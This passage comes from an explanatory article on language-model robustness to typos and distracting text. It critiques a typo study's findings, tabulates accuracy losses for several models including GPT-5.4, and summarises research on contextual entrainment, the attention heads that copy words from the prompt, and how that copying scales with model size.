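The arithmetic results have a more serious problem, because the study allowed typos in numbers, which can change the right answer. On questions the models had first answered correctly, they went wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers to the altered problem, which weakens the study's conclusion that numbers are especially fragile because nothing else in the text can replace them. The restoration experiment has the same flaw, since restoring the clean tokens also restores the original numbers.

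Diverted attention doesn't explain which models resist best either. The table shows the share of attention that fell on damaged tokens after letter swaps, and each model's average accuracy loss across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Attention on damaged tokens | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31% | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 17.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 15.7 |

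Qwen gave damaged tokens three times as much attention as Llama did but lost only one point more.

The study also tested GPT-5.4, using 100 questions from each benchmark, and got a surprising result on reasoning.

| GPT-5.4, average accuracy | Original | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Neighbouring-key typos lowered the model's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points at high reasoning effort. The study suggests that a longer chain of reasoning spreads an early misreading instead of correcting it. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. A difference of 5.4 points on 400 questions could be chance, and the pattern was reversed on PIQA, where the model lost 16 points without reasoning and 8 with it.

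A model can lose more points under one prompting method and still score higher with it. Swapped letters lowered GPT-4o's score on school arithmetic by 2 points when it answered directly and by 20 when it worked step by step, but after the swaps it still scored 70% with steps, compared with 40% without them.

Repeating the GPT-5.4 test with several thousand questions, protected numbers and every effort level would show whether the effect is real. Testing the fragment explanation requires training models. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, splitting ordinary words in varied ways for one of them so that it learns to handle fragments. If that copy handles typos better than the other, but synonyms and distractors no better, unfamiliar fragments are probably an important cause.

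### How models copy from the context

A distractor may also work in a simpler way, because a model tends to repeat words that appear in its prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", sometimes with another sentence in front. After "Japan is in Asia", the models gave "Asia" a higher score. Putting a single random word in front also raised that word's score. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and appearing in the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times as likely.

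Niu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the units that each handle part of a model's attention. In questions about capital cities, the misleading word ranked about 1,757th among Llama 3.1 8B's possible next tokens when there was no distraction. Adding a distracting sentence raised it to about 38th on average. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered it again to about 1,290th and hardly affected the model's other abilities. This is good evidence that these heads cause the copying, although different kinds of question involved different heads.

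The experiment is weaker evidence about wrong answers, because the right capital ranked first on average whether or not a distracting sentence was present. The copying was rarely strong enough to change the answer, but it should matter more when the right answer has only a small lead.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how copying changes with size in two families of small base models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. They fitted the curve

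E = a · Nᵇ,

where E is the rise in the misleading word's score, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. If b is negative, larger models copy less. For Cerebras-GPT, b was −0.33 after a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", but +0.22 after a random word. From the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, to the largest, with 13 billion, the effect of false statements fell from 9.69 to 2.30. The effect of random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models showed the same opposite trends.

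Larger models in these families were therefore better at resisting false claims and worse at ignoring meaningless words. This fits the general finding that size protects against some disturbances and not others. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, none had post-training, and a word's score can change without the model giving a wrong answer, so the curves can't be used to predict how a commercial model in 2026 will behave.

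Copying also can't explain every effect of irrelevant text. If a model reads that the bakery opened 12 years ago and answers Mira's problem with 12, it may have copied the number. If it answers 31, it has added 12 to the right result, and 31 appears nowhere in the question. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their pseudo-words, which overlap almost not at all with the questions or answers. Making those words more likely shouldn't favour a wrong option, yet adding the pseudo-words changed every model's results.

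Testers can check for copying without access to a model's internals. They can give each question several distractors with different numbers, then compare how often the model gives a particular wrong answer when that number is shown and when it is absent. With an open model, researchers can also switch off the copying heads during a full distractor test. If flips fall well below their usual level while accuracy on clean questions holds, copying is a cause of wrong answers and not just of higher scores.

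### What outsiders cannot settle

None of this explains why GPT-5.5 is steadier than GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have trained it on more text with irrelevant details, changed its post-training, made it larger or done something else. Its training data may also have included more of the benchmark questions, and a model is less likely to change an answer it has memorised. Laboratories don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so most explanations of such differences are inferred from how the models behave.

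Outsiders can still rule out some explanations. If GPT-5.5 is just as steady on newly written questions, memorised answers are not the reason. If its advantage holds for typos as well as pseudo-words, resistance to irrelevant text alone does not explain it. But several changes in training can produce the same behaviour, and testing the finished models cannot show which of them did.

Experiments on open models can show that a cause is possible. The OLMo 3 results, for example, make it reasonable to suspect post-training when a new commercial model is less stable than its predecessor. They don't show that post-training is the cause, because another laboratory may use different data and methods, and its models are probably much larger than 7 billion parameters. The laboratories could find out by running the same wording test on the checkpoints they save during training and seeing at which stage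 the difference appears.
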